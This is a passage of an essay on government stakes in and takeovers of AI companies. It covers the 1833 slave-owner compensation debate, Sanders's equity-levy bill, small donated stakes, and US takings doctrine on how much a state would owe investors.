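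Parliament faced this objection in June 1833, when it debated compensation for slave owners two days before Charles Grant presented the East India bargain. Edward Stanley, the Colonial Secretary, had planned a loan of £15 million to the planters but now proposed a grant of £20 million. According to The Spectator, he said the enslaved people, not the planters, would have repaid the loan. His plan also required them to keep working as apprentices before becoming fully free.

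Several MPs who disliked the sum accepted that the slave owners had a claim. Charles Buller said that "whatever was sanctioned by the municipal law was property", however objectionable. On this view, the state had made slavery lawful and shared responsibility for it, so it could not make people who had relied on the law bear the whole cost of ending it. But Buller valued the slaves at £22 each on average and thought £12 million would be enough. George Pryme wanted to pay only for people imported from Africa, arguing that no Act had ever recognised the planters' right to those people's children.

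Stanley also defended payment as a way to get abolition passed. Ministers had considered separate bills for abolition and compensation, but feared that one might pass and the other fail. They joined the two so that the planters would learn of both at once. Payment made to get a law passed can be justified even if the recipients deserve nothing, just as paying a ransom can be right even though the kidnapper hasn't earned it.

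John Jervis rejected this reasoning. He was willing to compensate the owners for property but would not vote "one farthing by way of conciliation", and he called the extra £5 million unconstitutional. Buller complained that ministers had given in to the more active of the two sides. The West Indian interest had first asked for £44 million, which made £20 million look moderate.

Thomas Fowell Buxton, who led the abolitionists in the Commons, tried to hold back half the money until the apprenticeships ended and the former slaves had full rights. This would have given the owners a reason to see emancipation through. The House rejected his amendment by 277 votes to 142, rejected a return to £15 million by 304 to 56, and approved the full grant by 296 to 77. The larger sum clearly had solid support, but we can't tell from these votes whether abolition would have passed without it.

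The grant is much stronger evidence of the planters' political power than of their right to payment. Buller's argument about shared responsibility could justify dividing the loss between owners and taxpayers, but it doesn't explain why the enslaved people, who had the best claim of anyone, received nothing. Parliament also gave little weight to whether owners could have foreseen abolition, although it had banned the slave trade in 1807 and anyone who bought a plantation in the 1820s knew that slavery itself was under attack.

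Kaplow raises two general problems with buying off opponents of a reform, and both fit this case well. The money tends to go to the losers with the most influence, whether or not the reform is good. And people who expect the state to buy them out of a harmful privilege have more reason to seek one.

An AI company's ordinary business is not comparable to a slave plantation's, because slavery wronged people in every use of the "property", while the same data centre can run a dangerous model or store a hospital's records. The moral objection to compensating slave owners therefore applies to AI investors only where their profits depend on exposing other people to serious dangers without their consent, and it gives no reason to take the buildings without compensation.

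### Do the developers' own warnings count against their investors?

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. An investor who bought shares after reading it could hardly be surprised if the government later restricted the technology. A critic could add that these investors chose to profit from a product that its makers had called a possible danger to everyone.

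The heads of these companies were warning about the technology, which doesn't mean that investors agreed to lose their property without payment. The state controls many dangerous things, including explosives and nuclear fuel, but private companies can still own the factories that make them. Some investors had also bought their shares years before the statement, when they had less warning.

Reducing compensation because of such warnings would also penalise honesty. If two companies built equally dangerous models and only one admitted it, that company's shareholders would get less. Its managers would soon learn to say nothing, and the government would lose information that it needs more than the money it would save.

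The warnings weaken one part of the investors' claim. Suppose a company is worth 150, of which 50 comes from expected sales of a model so dangerous that the government would ban it whoever owned it. Investors who had been told of the danger have a weak case for the 50, but their claim to the other 100 is unaffected. If the government instead took the model and used it for its own purposes, it could not fairly refuse to pay on the ground that the model was too dangerous to have any value.

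## What have current proposals for public ownership of AI companies offered to pay?

In December 2026, no live proposal for public ownership of American AI companies offered investors the market price of their shares. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would take half the stock without payment. OpenAI has discussed donating a small stake to the government, and President Trump has said he might want one but has not named terms. The plan Schneier on Security published in August would nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic only if investors rejected them, when their shares might be worth very little. The closest working precedent is the government's purchase of 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025.

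| Proposal or deal | What the public gets | What the owners get | Who controls the company | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | Half of every class of stock | Nothing | Private holders and a public commission, with half the votes each | In committee |
| Trump administration's talks | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | No published terms |
| OpenAI's reported offer | 1 to 5 per cent of the stock | Nothing, since the stake would be a gift | Not specified | Discussions only |
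| Nationalisation after market failure | OpenAI and Anthropic, as public agencies | Probably little | The government | A published proposal |
| Intel purchase | 9.9 per cent of the stock | $8.9 billion, paid to the company | Intel's board, with no government seat | Completed in 2025 |

### Half the stock and half the votes

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. It would cover any company that earns more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips, large models or advanced robotics. A company with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business.

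The company would issue new shares to the Treasury. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to issue another 100. An investor with ten shares would keep all ten, but their stake would fall from 10 per cent to 5 per cent. The Treasury would receive half of each class of stock, so founders could not keep control through special shares with extra votes.

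The bill has no clause for paying the existing owners. "We're not buying it. We're getting it," Sanders said, according to Fortune (2026).

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, describes the levy as a one-time tax, but the bill would apply it again whenever a company issued more shares, including shares for employees. Suppose a company is worth 100 after the first levy, with private holders and the public owning 50 each. It then raises 20 from new investors and is worth 120. The public must still own half, so its stake grows to 60. The new investors expect shares worth the 20 they paid, which leaves the original private holders with 40.

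Those holders would break even only if the company turned the 20 into something worth 40. Borrowing would not trigger the levy, so companies would have a strong reason to pay for new data centres with debt.

The $7 trillion estimate implies that the companies covered are worth about $14 trillion. OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion in the autumn, and investors had valued Anthropic at close to $1 trillion earlier in the year. Half of their combined value would be about $1.2 trillion, so most of the fund would have to come from other companies, such as chipmakers and the owners of data centres.

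The fund would pay out 5 per cent of its value each year, or about $350 billion, which Sanders's office says is more than $1,000 for everyone in America. The source of the cash is unclear, because the bill does not require the fund to sell shares and a company that makes no profit is unlikely to pay dividends. Sanders answered "We will see what happens" when a reporter asked what would happen if the companies stayed unprofitable.

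His office also promises that the companies, not the government, will bear any loss in their value. The public would have spent nothing on the shares, so it could not lose money it had invested, but the fund would lose half of any value the companies lost.

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would cast the public's votes and choose its representatives on each board. The president would nominate the members from lists supplied by congressional leaders, and the Senate would confirm them. With half the votes, the commission could block most shareholder decisions but could not pass them alone. The representatives would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the expense of the other shareholders.

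Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists no action since it was referred to committee on the day Sanders introduced it, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”* reported that he called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech in December, but the bill he plans to reintroduce next year is a different one, which would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

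### Is the levy a tax or a taking?

American courts do not treat ordinary taxes as takings, so investors get no compensation if the levy is a tax. But if it is a taking, the government owes them just compensation, and the fund could begin with a debt as large as its assets.

The law professor Ilya Somin argues in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (The Volokh Conspiracy) that the transfer is plainly a taking. Stock is private property, he writes, and taking half of it is as much a taking as seizing half of someone's house. The Supreme Court found a taking when New York made a building owner give up a small part of a roof for a cable box. Somin argues that calling the transfer a tax doesn't change this, because by the same logic the government could take a whole house by calling it a tax payable in land-use rights.

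Somin is right that the label cannot settle the question. An investor with ten shares loses half their value under the bill. A defender of the bill could answer that he keeps all ten, since the company issues new shares, but that makes little difference to him.

The better reply is that Congress could take the same money through an ordinary tax. Suppose a company's shares are worth 100 because of the profits it will pay out. A permanent 50 per cent tax on those payouts would reduce their value to 50, just as the levy would, and give the public the same income. The federal tax on corporate profits was about that high, at 52 per cent, for much of the 1950s.

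However, no ordinary tax gives the government half the votes in a company. Somin points out that control is a central part of owning property and that Sanders openly wants it. The press release for the bill promises the public "Control Over the Future of AI", which would make it harder for government lawyers to defend the bill as a way of raising revenue.

The levy would probably count as a tax only if a company could pay it in money, but the bill accepts only newly issued shares. A government that only wanted revenue would accept cash or non-voting shares.

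The size of the levy would also have to depend on the activity being taxed. The Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, which would be unworkable for a levy on a few companies. The bill avoids that rule by calling the levy an excise, which is a tax on an activity, here "systemically important AI activity". But a company with $201 million in AI sales would lose half its stock, the same share as one with $50 billion, while a company with $199 million would lose none. This looks much more like a tax on owning the company than on its sales or computing.

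If Sanders redrafted the bill with a cash option and an amount based on sales or profits, it would have a much better chance in court but would no longer give the public control. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) concludes only that companies or their shareholders may challenge the bill's constitutionality, a more cautious view than Somin's.

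### Did the public build the models?

Sanders doesn't think the owners deserve payment, because he believes the public supplied much of what they own. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he argued that AI "is built on the collective knowledge of humanity" and that its wealth should benefit humanity. The bill's findings include the stronger claim that "a small number of oligarchs" essentially stole the work of writers, artists, scientists and others.

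Somin replies that this would justify confiscating almost anything, since houses, refrigerators and his own books also depend on earlier people's knowledge. He argues that if AI companies broke copyright law, the people whose work they used should sue for damages, and that giving stock to the government would do nothing for those people.

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to Sanders's comparison with the public funds of Alaska and Norway. He notes that those funds hold revenue from resources the governments already owned or controlled, Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*.

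Sanders's argument is stronger than Somin's comparison with refrigerators suggests. A refrigerator maker uses general knowledge but pays for its steel, whereas AI developers copied particular books and pictures, often without paying for them. This supports paying the people who made those works. It does not explain why the public should own half of a chipmaker, whose products were not trained on them, or why Americans should receive the whole return on work from around the world.

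Dutt and Naoroji made a similar argument about the East India Company. They said India was paying for assets that its own wealth had helped to create. Their case was simpler in one respect, because the Indian taxpayers who had supplied the wealth also paid the dividend.

### The offers of a small stake

In June, Trump raised the idea of a government stake, telling reporters, "You make them a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). The Congressional Research Service found that no details were public as of July. On 1 October, Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported that when TIME magazine asked him about the two companies, he said, "I might. Maybe I could do that." He firmly rejected nationalising the leading AI laboratories in the same interview, according to TGCOM24's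 *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*.

He was equally vague in late November about Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* quotes him saying he had thought about a stake but "didn't bring it up".

In April, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a share in the growth of AI. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reports that the company has discussed donating 1 to 5 per cent of its stock, at no cost to taxpayers. Mint reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested other leading AI companies should contribute similar stakes. At a valuation of $1.4 trillion, OpenAI's donation would be worth $14 billion to $70 billion.

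Shareholders might accept this without payment because it could protect them from a larger loss. Giving up 5 per cent for certain is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of losing 50 per cent by at least ten percentage points. They might also hope for friendlier regulation, in which case the government would be compensating them with favours that do not appear in any budget.

Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the administration as of July, according to a source cited in CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. It has since pledged 5 per cent of its shares to its own public benefit fund, subject to its stockholders' approval. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reports that the company has not yet explained how the fund will choose whom to help. Under this plan, the public would own nothing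 and have no say in where the money went.

### What Intel's owners got

The US government invested $8.9 billion in Intel for about 9.9 per cent of its common stock and took no board seat. The money came from federal grants and awards it had already promised the company, and Intel issued the new shares below their market price. Intel's other shareholders therefore gave up nearly a tenth of the company for money they had expected it to receive anyway.

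The price implied that the whole of Intel was worth about $90 billion. The shares later rose sharply. TGCOM24 repeats a claim that the stake had earned $60 billion by October 2026, which would put Intel's value at nearly $700 billion. Even if the claim is right, the gain is only on paper until the government sells. The public can gain a lot by buying into a company when its price is low, but a government that follows this example will also own some shares that fall.

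The Intel deal would be hard to repeat with OpenAI. At a valuation of $1.4 trillion, a 9.9 per cent stake would cost about $139 billion, roughly five times the government's total corporate investments so far, as reported in Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026). OpenAI can also raise money from private investors, while Intel was depending on federal grants.

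Budget rules also make buying shares less attractive than accepting donated ones. They count a stock purchase as spending and largely ignore what the government may get back, so a stake bought at a fair price looks like a loss.

### Buying after a collapse

Under Schneier on Security's plan, the price of the two companies would depend on how far their market value had fallen. If OpenAI fell from $1.4 trillion to $200 billion but could still pay its debts, its owners would have a claim to about $200 billion. If it owed more than it owned, the shareholders would get nothing and the dispute would be over its lenders' claims, as it was when the Dutch state took over the Dutch East India Company.

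Share prices might collapse because investors had decided that the companies could never earn back what they had spent on data centres, even though the models still worked. The government could then acquire useful assets for much less than they had cost.

A government with this plan would have to be careful not to cause the failure, since it both regulates AI companies and buys from them. It would also have to avoid letting investors count on a generous rescue. Sanders's bill guards against this by forbidding the use of the fund to save a failing company.

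In the autumn of 2026, investors were far from rejecting either company. OpenAI was raising money at its highest valuation yet, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

### Should the state be a shareholder at all?

In *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety*, written for the Cato Institute, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) object that the government would own the companies it regulates and buys from. An official might hesitate to enforce a rule that lowered the value of the public's shares, or might give a contract to a company because the government owned part of it. They also doubt that any deal can be truly voluntary when the government decides on the company's contracts, data centres and antitrust cases.

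Huddleston and DeHaven point to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which the government labelled a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to change its product. An official with shares and board seats would have more ways to apply pressure, and might try to influence what chatbots tell people or gain access to their private conversations. They also quote Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, who credits America's lead in technology to policies that encouraged "robust private-sector entrepreneurialism".

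The dispute with Anthropic can be used against them, because the government put pressure on the company without owning any shares. Keeping the state off company boards would leave most of that power in place. The government also already has a financial interest in AI profits, since it taxes corporate profits at 21 per cent, so a 5 per cent stake would add only modestly to its reasons to want the companies to grow.

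But a tax applies to competitors equally. A government that owned part of OpenAI and none of Anthropic would have a reason to favour OpenAI. Sanders's bill avoids this by taking the same share of every large company. American Action Forum objects that one owner would then have representatives on the boards of companies that are supposed to compete. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate them, but this ban would be hard to enforce when all the representatives have the same goals.

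The bill does more than the existing stakes to limit political interference. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party, the president could remove them only for misconduct or neglect, and the commission would have to publish its votes every quarter. But if courts struck down the limit on removal, a president could control half the votes in every large AI company. Somin warns supporters of the bill not to create powers they would not want their opponents to use, though this warning applies much less to nonvoting shares.

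In his argument about innovation, Thierer does not address the possibility that a company will develop something too dangerous to release. Competition may make this more likely if each company fears that a rival will release its version first. Somin answers that the government should restrict dangerous uses directly, which would not require it to own anything.

### Paying for profits or for control

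In *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Mallaby and Patterson ask whether government stakes are a cost of national security or a fund to benefit households. The two aims call for different payments.

A fund that buys shares at full market price does not transfer existing wealth to the public. If the government pays $70 billion for 5 per cent of OpenAI, the public gives up as much as it receives, and it gains only if the shares do better than other uses of the money. To transfer existing wealth, the government has to give the owners less than their shares are worth, through a tax, a gift or a discount. Sanders and Altman both accept this, although they disagree about whether the public should get 50 per cent or 5 per cent.

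A government that wants to control a dangerous model needs authority over it but doesn't particularly need the company's profits. Suppose a company is worth 100, and a public veto over its riskiest product would reduce that to 80. If the government took only the veto, full compensation would be 20, or less if it could have banned the product anyway. Under Sanders's bill, private holders would keep half of the remaining 80, so they would lose 60. Only 20 of that loss would come from the veto, and the rest would have nothing to do with safety.

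The US government has obtained some control over US Steel without taking a share of its profits. IANS's *US bill seeks 50% stake in AI companies* (2026) reports that the government received a "golden share" with special governance rights as a condition of approving the company's sale to Nippon Steel. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would regulate AI companies. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the bill would ban superintelligence, require government approval for advanced models and let officials order dangerous systems to be disabled. Companies that broke the law could forfeit the assets involved, but owners of companies that obeyed it would keep their shares.

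OpenAI's offer would do little for safety. If one of its models proved dangerous, a government with 5 per cent of the stock would still have to regulate the company or take it over, and then settle with the owners of the other 95 per cent.

Sanders's fund is meant to serve both aims, which could easily conflict. If the commission slowed the companies down and their value fell by 30 per cent, a yearly payment of $1,000 would fall to $700. People who relied on the money might press the commission to let the companies go faster.

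## What would the law require a government to pay for an AI developer?

Under United States law, the government could owe anything from nothing to the company's full market value, depending mainly on what it did with the property after taking control. A court applying the Fifth Amendment's rule of just compensation would ask first whether someone with the power to authorise the takeover had done so, then whether it amounted to a taking, and only then how much the owners should get. British and European courts have given governments more room to pay less.

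### Who can order a seizure?

In April 1952, during the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a nationwide strike. President Truman feared a shortage of weapons and, without asking Congress, ordered the Secretary of Commerce to seize and run most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and two months later the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for them in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952).

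Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that a president needs authority from the Constitution or an Act of Congress, and that Truman had neither. The five justices who agreed with him each wrote separately. According to the encyclopedia article *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer 343 U.S. 579 (1952)*, only Black and William Douglas insisted on specific authority for a seizure. Robert Jackson's opinion, which later courts have relied on most, gave considerable weight to what Congress wanted. In 1947 Congress had considered and rejected letting presidents seize plants during labour disputes, so Truman was acting against its wishes. A president who seized an AI laboratory in an emergency that Congress had never considered would have a somewhat better case.

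Douglas argued that only Congress could order a seizure or approve one afterwards, because a seizure creates a debt to the owners and only Congress can appropriate the money to pay it.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gave presidents the power to requisition property for defence, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. What remains of the Act lets the president put defence orders ahead of those from other customers. The Selective Service law also allows the government to take over a plant that refuses certain military orders, if the government pays fair compensation, but Congress wrote that provision with factories in mind. To take over all of OpenAI or Anthropic, a president would almost certainly need Congress to pass a new law.

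If a court finds a seizure unauthorised, it usually orders the government to return the property, as happened with the steel mills. The amount the government must pay becomes an issue when the seizure was authorised.

### Banning an asset and taking it

The most important rule for a dangerous technology comes from Mugler v. Kansas (1887), in which the Supreme Court held that Kansas owed a brewery owner nothing after it banned the manufacture of alcohol. Peter Mugler had built his brewery in Salina in 1877, when beer was legal. The state passed the ban a few years later, and the property, worth $10,000 as a brewery, was worth no more than $2,500 for any other use. Kansas had only stopped Mugler from using the property in a way that the legislature considered harmful to the public. It had not taken the brewery for its own use, and he still owned the building.

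The Court went further in Miller v. Schoene (1928). Red cedars can carry a fungus that does them little harm but ruins apple crops, and Virginia ordered owners to cut down infected cedars near orchards. The owners could keep the timber but got nothing for the standing trees. They had done nothing wrong, and their trees were a danger only because somebody else grew apples nearby. The Court still allowed Virginia to destroy the cedars to save an industry the state valued more.

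The Court drew the same distinction in its decisions on wartime mines. In 1943 the federal government took possession of a coal company's mine to prevent a strike, and in United States v. Pewee Coal (1951) the Court made the government pay for losses caused by its management of the mine. In 1942 the government had ordered gold mines to close to free miners and equipment for the war effort. The Court refused the gold companies compensation in 1958 because the government had never occupied or used their mines.

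On this reasoning, a government might owe nothing for banning a dangerous model, but it would owe the model's value if it took the model to use in its own agencies.

Officials can describe almost any measure as preventing harm. In Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council (1992), a man had paid $975,000 for two beach lots before the state barred him from building on them. The Court observed that the ban could equally be described as preventing damage to the coast or as getting the public a free nature reserve. It held that the state must pay if a regulation leaves land with no economic use, unless older legal principles, such as the law of nuisance, already ruled out the use. This protects landowners better than AI developers, because the Court added that people who own goods for sale, unlike landowners, should expect that a new rule might make their property worthless.

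When a regulation leaves property with some value, as most do, courts apply the test from Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City (1978). The owners of Grand Central Terminal wanted to build an office tower above it, and the city refused because the station was a landmark. The Court considered how much the refusal cost the owners, how far it upset the reasonable expectations behind their investment, and whether its "character" resembled that of a seizure. It found no taking, since the owners could still run the station at a reasonable return. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, calls the meaning of the last factor "often mysterious".

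The Penn Central test usually favours the government. Courts compare the loss with the value of the whole property, so a rule that made one model worthless might count as only a moderate loss to a company that owned several models.

### Trade secrets and the xAI case

A model's weights are information, and the law protects them mainly as a trade secret. Musser explains that copyright requires a human author, but a mathematical process produces the weights. Patents cover only some AI inventions. A trade secret is fragile property because it loses its legal protection if anyone publishes it.

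In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co. (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment protects trade secrets as property if state law recognises them. To sell its pesticides, Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency its test data, which the agency could use when it considered competitors' products.

Monsanto's rights depended on when it submitted its data. Between 22 October 1972 and 30 September 1978, the law guaranteed the confidentiality of trade secrets, so disclosing those submitted in that period, or using them in ways the law did not authorise, could be a taking. According to CaseMine's summary, Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted outside that period. An AI developer that lets the government test its models therefore has good reason to get a written promise of secrecy.

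Monsanto could not stop the agency from using the data, however. The Court told it to claim compensation under the Tucker Act, which allows people to sue the United States for money. An AI developer in the same position could not stop the government either, but it could sue for compensation.

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, is using the takings doctrine to challenge a California law, AB 2013. Since January 2026 the law has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including where it came from, how much there is and whether it contains copyrighted work. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, arguing that California was in effect appropriating its trade secrets and that, even if it wasn't, the law did enough damage to count as a taking under the Penn Central test.

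Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, doubted both arguments. A developer can reveal that it filters its data without revealing how, and OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries. He also thought that investors in such a new industry could not reasonably assume it would stay unregulated. xAI has a stronger case on older models, because the law covers those released since 2022. California can argue that developers accept disclosure as a condition of doing business there, but a company cannot now withdraw a product it released three years ago.

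On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that xAI had argued mostly from what AI companies do in general and had not alleged that its own datasets or cleaning methods were distinctive. The day after it sued, xAI had published a short summary of its data, which it said revealed no secrets. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that the takings claim was unlikely to succeed "as pled", so xAI could try again with more specific facts.

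The judges who heard xAI's appeal on 18 November appeared sceptical of it and mentioned recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). They had not published a decision by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

Even a final defeat for xAI would reveal little about a takeover, because a summary of training data is worth far less than a model. Philip Morris v. Reilly (2002) is an older but closer case. A Massachusetts law would have required tobacco companies to give the state their ingredient lists, which it could then publish, and a federal appeals court struck the law down. Musser describes this as the only time a court has invalidated an entire statute for taking trade secrets without compensation. Of the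 two judges in the majority, one thought that publication wiped out the property completely, while the other relied on Penn Central. On either view, a court would probably strike down an order to publish a model's weights unless it came with payment or a very strong safety reason.

### Shutting down a model, testing it or seizing it

Suppose the government orders a developer to stop running a model because it can help people make biological weapons. The developer keeps its data centres and its other models, much as Mugler kept his building. If the danger is real and the order also covers equally dangerous models from other companies, the owners will probably get no compensation. A temporary order would be even easier to defend, because in 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking.

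The owners would have a better claim to compensation if officials singled out their company or had no evidence of danger. They would have a much better one if the government shut the model down and kept a copy for itself, because it would then be taking property for its own use, which Kansas did not do when it banned beer.

A duty to let officials test a model before its release is more like a safety inspection. In Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken property by giving union organisers access to farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. But it said ordinary health and safety inspections would generally not be takings. The government could also require testing as a condition of a licence to sell the model, though the courts limit what it can demand in exchange for permission to do business.

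The Court discussed that limit in Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015), a dispute over a federal programme that made raisin growers hand over part of their crop. The government relied on Monsanto to argue that the growers gave up those raisins in return for being allowed to sell the rest. Chief Justice John Roberts answered that Monsanto concerned dangerous pesticides, while raisins are a healthy snack. A model that can help users attack computer networks is easier to compare to the pesticides, so the government could probably insist on testing it. The government would find it much harder to justify passing the developer's methods to a rival, or using the model without charge for ordinary government work.

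Seizing the weights for public use is the clearest taking. Horne, a case about raisins, established that the government must pay when it takes possession of goods, just as it must for land. But unlike raisins, weights can be copied. If the government makes a copy, keeps it secret and leaves the original with the developer, the owners lose exclusive control but keep their business. Compensation might then be close to what a customer would pay for a licence. If the government takes every copy or fails to keep the weights secret, the owners lose the model's entire commercial value.

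The hardest case would be if a government took the weights to protect them from foreign spies and later found a use for them. In December 1941, the US Army blew up oil companies' terminals in Manila to keep them from the Japanese. It paid the companies for fuel and vehicles but not for the terminals, and in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that it didn't have to pay for them. If spies were about to steal a model, the government might also be able to delete it without paying. That argument would not cover a government that kept the model and used it.

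### What counts as just compensation

Once a court finds a taking, the owners normally get fair market value, the standard the U.S. Supreme Court applied in United States v. Miller (1943). The Court admitted that if similar property has not sold recently, the figure is at best "a guess by informed persons".

Miller arose because a new dam in California was going to flood a railway, and the government needed land to reroute it. When Congress authorised the project in August 1937, surveyors had already staked out possible routes, one of them across the owners' property. By the time the government took the land in December 1938, a settlement known as Boomtown had grown up there. The Court refused to let the owners count any rise in value after August 1937 that came from the likelihood of a government purchase. Three owners who had received $850 each in advance had to give some of it back, because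 the jury valued their land at less.

The Court also excluded any extra payment for property that suits its owner unusually well or that the government badly needs. American law therefore rules out Hermalin's proposal to pay owners what their property is worth in public use. Even if a model were very useful to the armed forces, its owners would get only what other buyers would have paid.

In *United States v. Cors* (1949), the U.S. Supreme Court extended this rule to whole markets. Cors had bought a worn-out steam tug from the Coast Guard in March 1942 for $2,875 and spent $5,699.78 on repairs. The government requisitioned it that October and offered him $9,000. A lower court put its market value at $15,500 and found that $5,000 of this came from wartime harbour traffic and the government's own need for ships.

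The Supreme Court held that Cors could be paid for any increase in value that came from his repairs or a general rise in prices, but not for the part that came from the government's need, which it called "a hold-up value, not a fair market value". The lower court had not separated these causes, so the justices could not say how much to deduct and reversed the award.

Separating the value created by the government's special demand from the rest would be far harder for an AI developer. Suppose investors value a company at 150, of which 100 comes from private customers, 30 from routine government contracts and 20 from a belief that the government would have to buy the company in a crisis. The owners would not be compensated for the 20. They could make a good case for being paid the 30, because the Court excluded only value that came from the government's "special or extraordinary demand", and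 a company that sells office software to government departments isn't exploiting an emergency.

When federal agencies buy land, the law requires appraisers to ignore decreases in value, as well as increases, caused by the project the land is for. The owners of an AI company would ask for the same treatment if threats of a takeover had lowered the company's price.

The U.S. Supreme Court has also treated expectations that depend on the government's permission differently from other expectations. In United States v. Fuller (1973), it denied ranchers compensation for the value that revocable permits to graze cattle on nearby federal land had added to their own land. In Almota Farmers Elevator v. United States, decided the same day, the Court let a tenant count the full useful life of buildings it had put up on rented land, because a buyer would have expected the landlord to renew the lease.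 An AI company with a data centre on federal land under a revocable permit would be in the ranchers' position, but it could use the tenant's argument for contracts that private customers were likely to renew.

### Paying for the business as well as the buildings

In November 1942 the Army took over the Kimball family's laundry in Omaha to wash clothes for soldiers. It kept most of the 180 employees, with one of the owners as manager, and returned the plant in March 1946. The family had no other plant, so it could not serve its old customers in the meantime. A jury awarded $70,000 a year in rent and $45,776.03 for unusual damage to the plant and machinery, but the trial judge had told the jurors to ignore the loss of customers.

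In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the U.S. Supreme Court approved the rent and sent the case back to decide compensation for the customer relationships. When the government takes a business property, it usually pays only for the premises, because the owner can move the business elsewhere. The Kimballs could not reasonably do that during a temporary takeover, so the Army had in effect taken the use of their customer relationships too. The Court also said that the usual rule does not apply when the government intends to carry on the business itself.

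A government that took over an AI developer and kept serving its customers would therefore have to pay for the customers and the working organisation as well as the chips and buildings. For the customers and organisation, it would owe only for value that the owners could have sold to someone else. It would not have to compensate founders for believing that their company was about to transform the world, unless other buyers shared that belief and would have paid more because of it.

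If the government took only the data centres and left the company free to rent computing elsewhere, it would probably owe nothing for customers the company lost in the meantime. The developer might not find enough computing at any price, but the Court has denied compensation for a lost business even when the owner could find no other suitable premises.

Compensation for a contract depends on whether the government takes the contract itself. In 1924, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government had taken a private buyer's contract when it requisitioned the buyer's unfinished ship during the First World War, and that the instalments already paid did not determine the compensation. The Court had denied compensation to a steel customer in 1923, after the government requisitioned its supplier's entire output, because the government had taken the steel and not the customer's contract. A state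 that took over an AI developer would pay for the developer's valuable contracts to buy chips, but businesses that had built products on its models might have no claim if the service stopped.

### The railroads and AIG

The United States has paid to take control of a whole industry. President Wilson took over the railroads in December 1917 under a 1916 Act of Congress. The Federal Control Act of March 1918 let him offer each company a yearly rent of up to its average operating income over the three years to June 1917. The rents came to roughly $900 million a year in total. A company that thought its offer too low could take its claim to referees and then to the Court of Claims.

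The government gave the railroads back in March 1920, after losing more than $1 billion on them. The rent protected the owners from these losses, and nobody had to decide what the railroads would sell for. The state paid the owners what they had been earning, as with the East India Company's dividend. This method would do little for the owners of an AI developer that had never made a profit, even if investors valued the company at hundreds of billions of dollars.

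The insurer American International Group (AIG) was about to fail in September 2008 when the Federal Reserve lent it up to $85 billion and demanded almost 80 per cent of its stock. Starr International, a large shareholder controlled by AIG's former chief executive, Maurice Greenberg, later sued the government for about $40 billion.

In 2015 Judge Thomas Wheeler of the Court of Federal Claims ruled that the Federal Reserve had no legal power to demand the stock. He awarded no money because he found that, without the loan, AIG would have gone bankrupt and its shares would have been worthless. In 2017 an appeals court threw out his ruling on the stock, holding that any claim belonged to AIG, whose board had decided not to sue.

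Shareholders in an AI developer could face both obstacles. If the company needed a government rescue, a court would ask what their shares would have been worth without the rescue. And if the directors accepted the government's terms, individual shareholders might be unable to challenge them.

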